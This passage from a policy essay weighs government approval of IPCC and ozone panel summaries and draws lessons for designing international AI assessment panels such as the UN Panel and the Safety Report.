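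The same study weakens the complaint that delegates make summaries unreadable. Review and approval raised a standard readability score, based on word and sentence length, in four cases out of eight. After approval, four of the eight summaries read about as easily as professionally edited summaries from the World Bank and the US National Climate Assessment. The other four scored noticeably worse, and all the summaries are hard for anyone outside the field to read.

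The material delegates deleted concerned responsibility and was relevant to talks then under way. The Berlin figures sorted countries into groups, and the section on international cooperation assessed agreements that the delegates' own governments had negotiated. De Pryck reports a similar finding from other researchers, that IPCC summaries tend to give a global, abstract account that avoids naming the actors or sectors involved. She adds that scientists may have contributed to this as much as governments.

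Government approval has seldom changed what the IPCC says about the climate, but it has narrowed what the summaries say about who is responsible and how well existing agreements work. The full chapters keep this material, but that only partly solves the problem because negotiators quote the summaries. A government-approved summary on AI would probably have the same problem with findings about which countries control the most advanced models, or whether a company's voluntary commitments had made any difference.

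Insulation would not remove every source of weak wording, however. No government approved the UN Panel's first report, and Ressa still called it "the minimum we all agree on". The Safety Report gave no probabilities for its four scenarios, although no government had asked for them to be left out. Any large group that has to agree tends to drop whatever its most sceptical members will not accept. Keeping governments out removes people with a stake in weakening the text, but cautious and unconvinced members remain.

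Nobody can measure how much of the IPCC's caution comes from governments, because no equivalent body works without them. The closest comparisons, UNEP's Global Environment Outlook and the biodiversity panel IPBES, also submit their summaries to governments for approval, so they offer little contrast.

### Did governments heed the reports they had approved?

Governments never edited the ozone panels' reports, yet they followed them more closely than they have followed any IPCC summary. Governments also approve the biodiversity panel's summaries, and biodiversity loss has continued. These cases count against the claim by defenders of approval that it gives governments joint ownership of the findings, since joint ownership should make governments more likely to act on them.

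American climate policy is another example. US delegates took part in approving IPCC summaries under both President George W. Bush and President Trump, but the change of president affected the US position much more than the approval did. According to Andresen and colleagues, Bush rejected the Kyoto Protocol but accepted the science behind it, while Trump appears to have rejected the IPCC's consensus altogether.

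But the comparison is biased against approval. Governments demand control over a text when they expect it to hurt their interests. Andresen and colleagues observe that scientific bodies get more autonomy where political conflict is weaker, as on ozone. Approved reports therefore deal with the harder problems, and governments would act on them less even if approval helped.

A fairer comparison would look at the same problem under different arrangements, and climate policy in the 1980s comes closest. Officials largely ignored the detached Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases, but they signed a convention within four years of founding the IPCC. This is the best evidence in these cases that involving officials helps. But the Advisory Group also lacked money, and by the time the IPCC reported, environmental groups, UN agencies and sympathetic politicians had made climate a higher political priority.

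Later successes raise similar doubts. Kowarsch and colleagues plausibly credit IPCC assessments with informing the Paris Agreement and building support for it, and Andresen and colleagues also think that climate policy would have achieved even less without the panel. Neither judgement separates the effect of the science from that of governments' signing off on it. The record does not show whether delegates would have agreed on a weaker goal in Paris if they had received the same chapters with a summary written by the authors alone.

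The stronger argument for involving governments is fairness. Andresen and colleagues report that rich countries tend to value scientific autonomy for its own sake, while many developing countries see "autonomous" science as work by the North for the North and therefore want political control at a later stage. The researchers conclude that highly contested global issues require some political control of the scientific process, but that scientists should be left alone to produce the knowledge.

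Their own cases do not show that this control has to extend to the wording. Developing countries could also gain influence through the choice of authors and questions, as they do on ozone, where the technology panel aims to draw about half its members from these countries. The UN Panel is now trying something like this on a more divisive subject. Its members won 117 votes in the Assembly, many from developing countries, without any promise that governments could edit the reports. Voting in favour is easy for a government, though, so it is too early to tell whether those 117 countries will use the Panel's reports.

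### Ozone: good panels or an easier problem?

Advocates of closer contact often cite ozone, where experts answer governments' questions and governments tighten the rules. Andresen and colleagues agree that the panels mattered, and say that science drives the ozone rules, unlike the others they studied. But they also list other things that helped, including the small number of producers, the available substitutes, the Multilateral Fund, the ten extra years developing countries had to comply, and the United States' push for strong rules. Only a few countries took part at first, which made consensus easier, and countries that joined later tended to accept the existing findings.

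Andresen and colleagues overstate the panels' influence when they present the panels as a cause of the Protocol's adoption in 1987. The panels published their first reports two years later.

The panels and the ease of the problem are also hard to treat as rival explanations. Andresen and colleagues say that ozone became a benign problem partly because the panels had reached a scientific consensus. The prospect of regulation also made the problem easier, since DuPont returned to research on substitutes only when it expected limits on CFCs. A researcher who scored the problem's difficulty in 1995 would therefore be counting some of the treaty's achievements as features of the problem.

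Methyl bromide is the best available test of the panels' influence because its producers had no substitute to sell. The committee's findings still helped bring the phase-out forward twice, so the panels had some effect even on a hard problem. But the later exemptions for American growers suggest that the panel could not make a powerful government keep to a deadline when a domestic industry objected.

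The easier problem is probably the more important of the two explanations for the success. But the panels also told governments how quickly users could manage without each chemical, information that favourable circumstances alone would not have provided.

### What carries over to AI

AI looks like a malign problem on Andresen and colleagues' scale because governments compete over it, companies stand to lose money, and experts disagree about how large some of the risks are. Scientific bodies have had the least effect in such conditions, whatever their design. The design of an AI panel is therefore unlikely to determine whether governments act, though it could determine whether they have a common set of facts to argue from.

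Disagreement among experts makes Haas's advice hard to follow. He would have scientists agree before they approach politicians, but on loss of control they may still disagree when governments have to choose. A government that wants to delay can also ask for better evidence, as Britain did over acid rain. De Pryck's account of the IPCC suggests another way. She distinguishes a consensus that keeps only the most robust, unanimous conclusions from one that accommodates several perspectives. For well-documented harms such as fraud, an AI panel can aim for unanimous conclusions. For forecasts, knowing who disagrees and by how much would help officials more, as when the Safety Report gave its forecasters' estimates of 20 and 8 per cent.

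Keeping diplomats away from the text does not reduce a panel's dependence on what a few companies choose to disclose. Andresen and colleagues would leave assessment to scientists and let other interested parties lobby later, because they think including those parties would make a global process unmanageable. The ozone treaty instead put producers on its committees, which worked for CFCs but not for methyl bromide. AI companies have no safer product ready to sell, so they are closer to the methyl bromide manufacturers. They should probably supply evidence and comment on drafts without deciding what the text says. They have that role in the Safety Report but not on the UN Panel.

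A panel that reports every year on AI could not follow most of the IPCC's procedure. It could shorten the approval session, but not the time that ministries need to read a draft and consult their own experts. If governments had to approve the main AI assessments, the panel would have to publish them less often.

Working quickly can also weaken the science. Oweke wrote for the Council on Foreign Relations that the long cycles of the climate and biodiversity panels allow extensive review, and that the UN Panel's short briefs get less scrutiny than its annual reports. Long review can still miss errors. The IPCC's 2007 report wrongly predicted that the Himalayas would lose their glaciers within 25 years, and the mistake did enough harm that the panel changed its procedures. The UN Panel contradicted itself on job statistics after six weeks of work. A yearly report at least lets a panel correct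 mistakes early, provided it does so openly.

No AI treaty yet requires its members to consider a panel's findings. The AI bodies could still be useful. The IPCC also began before there was a climate treaty, and Andresen and colleagues think that scientists have the most influence at this early stage, when governments are deciding whether a problem deserves attention. But scientists' warnings have seldom been enough by themselves. Scientists warned in 1900 that whalers were taking too many large whales, and the whaling nations ignored them for decades. On climate and ozone, UN agencies, campaigners and a few determined governments took up the warnings. The 22 countries behind the Finnish-Norwegian declaration may be starting to do the same for AI.

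The IPCC was also unusual in how soon negotiations followed its first assessment. The General Assembly opened treaty talks within months, in December 1990. On AI, governments have so far promised only to look for "common understandings" at the second Global Dialogue. They could go further, without a treaty or any change to the Panel's text, by agreeing to reply in writing to its main findings. This duty would be much weaker than the Montreal Protocol's rule on reviewing its controls, but a government that rejected a finding would have to give its reasons in front of the others.
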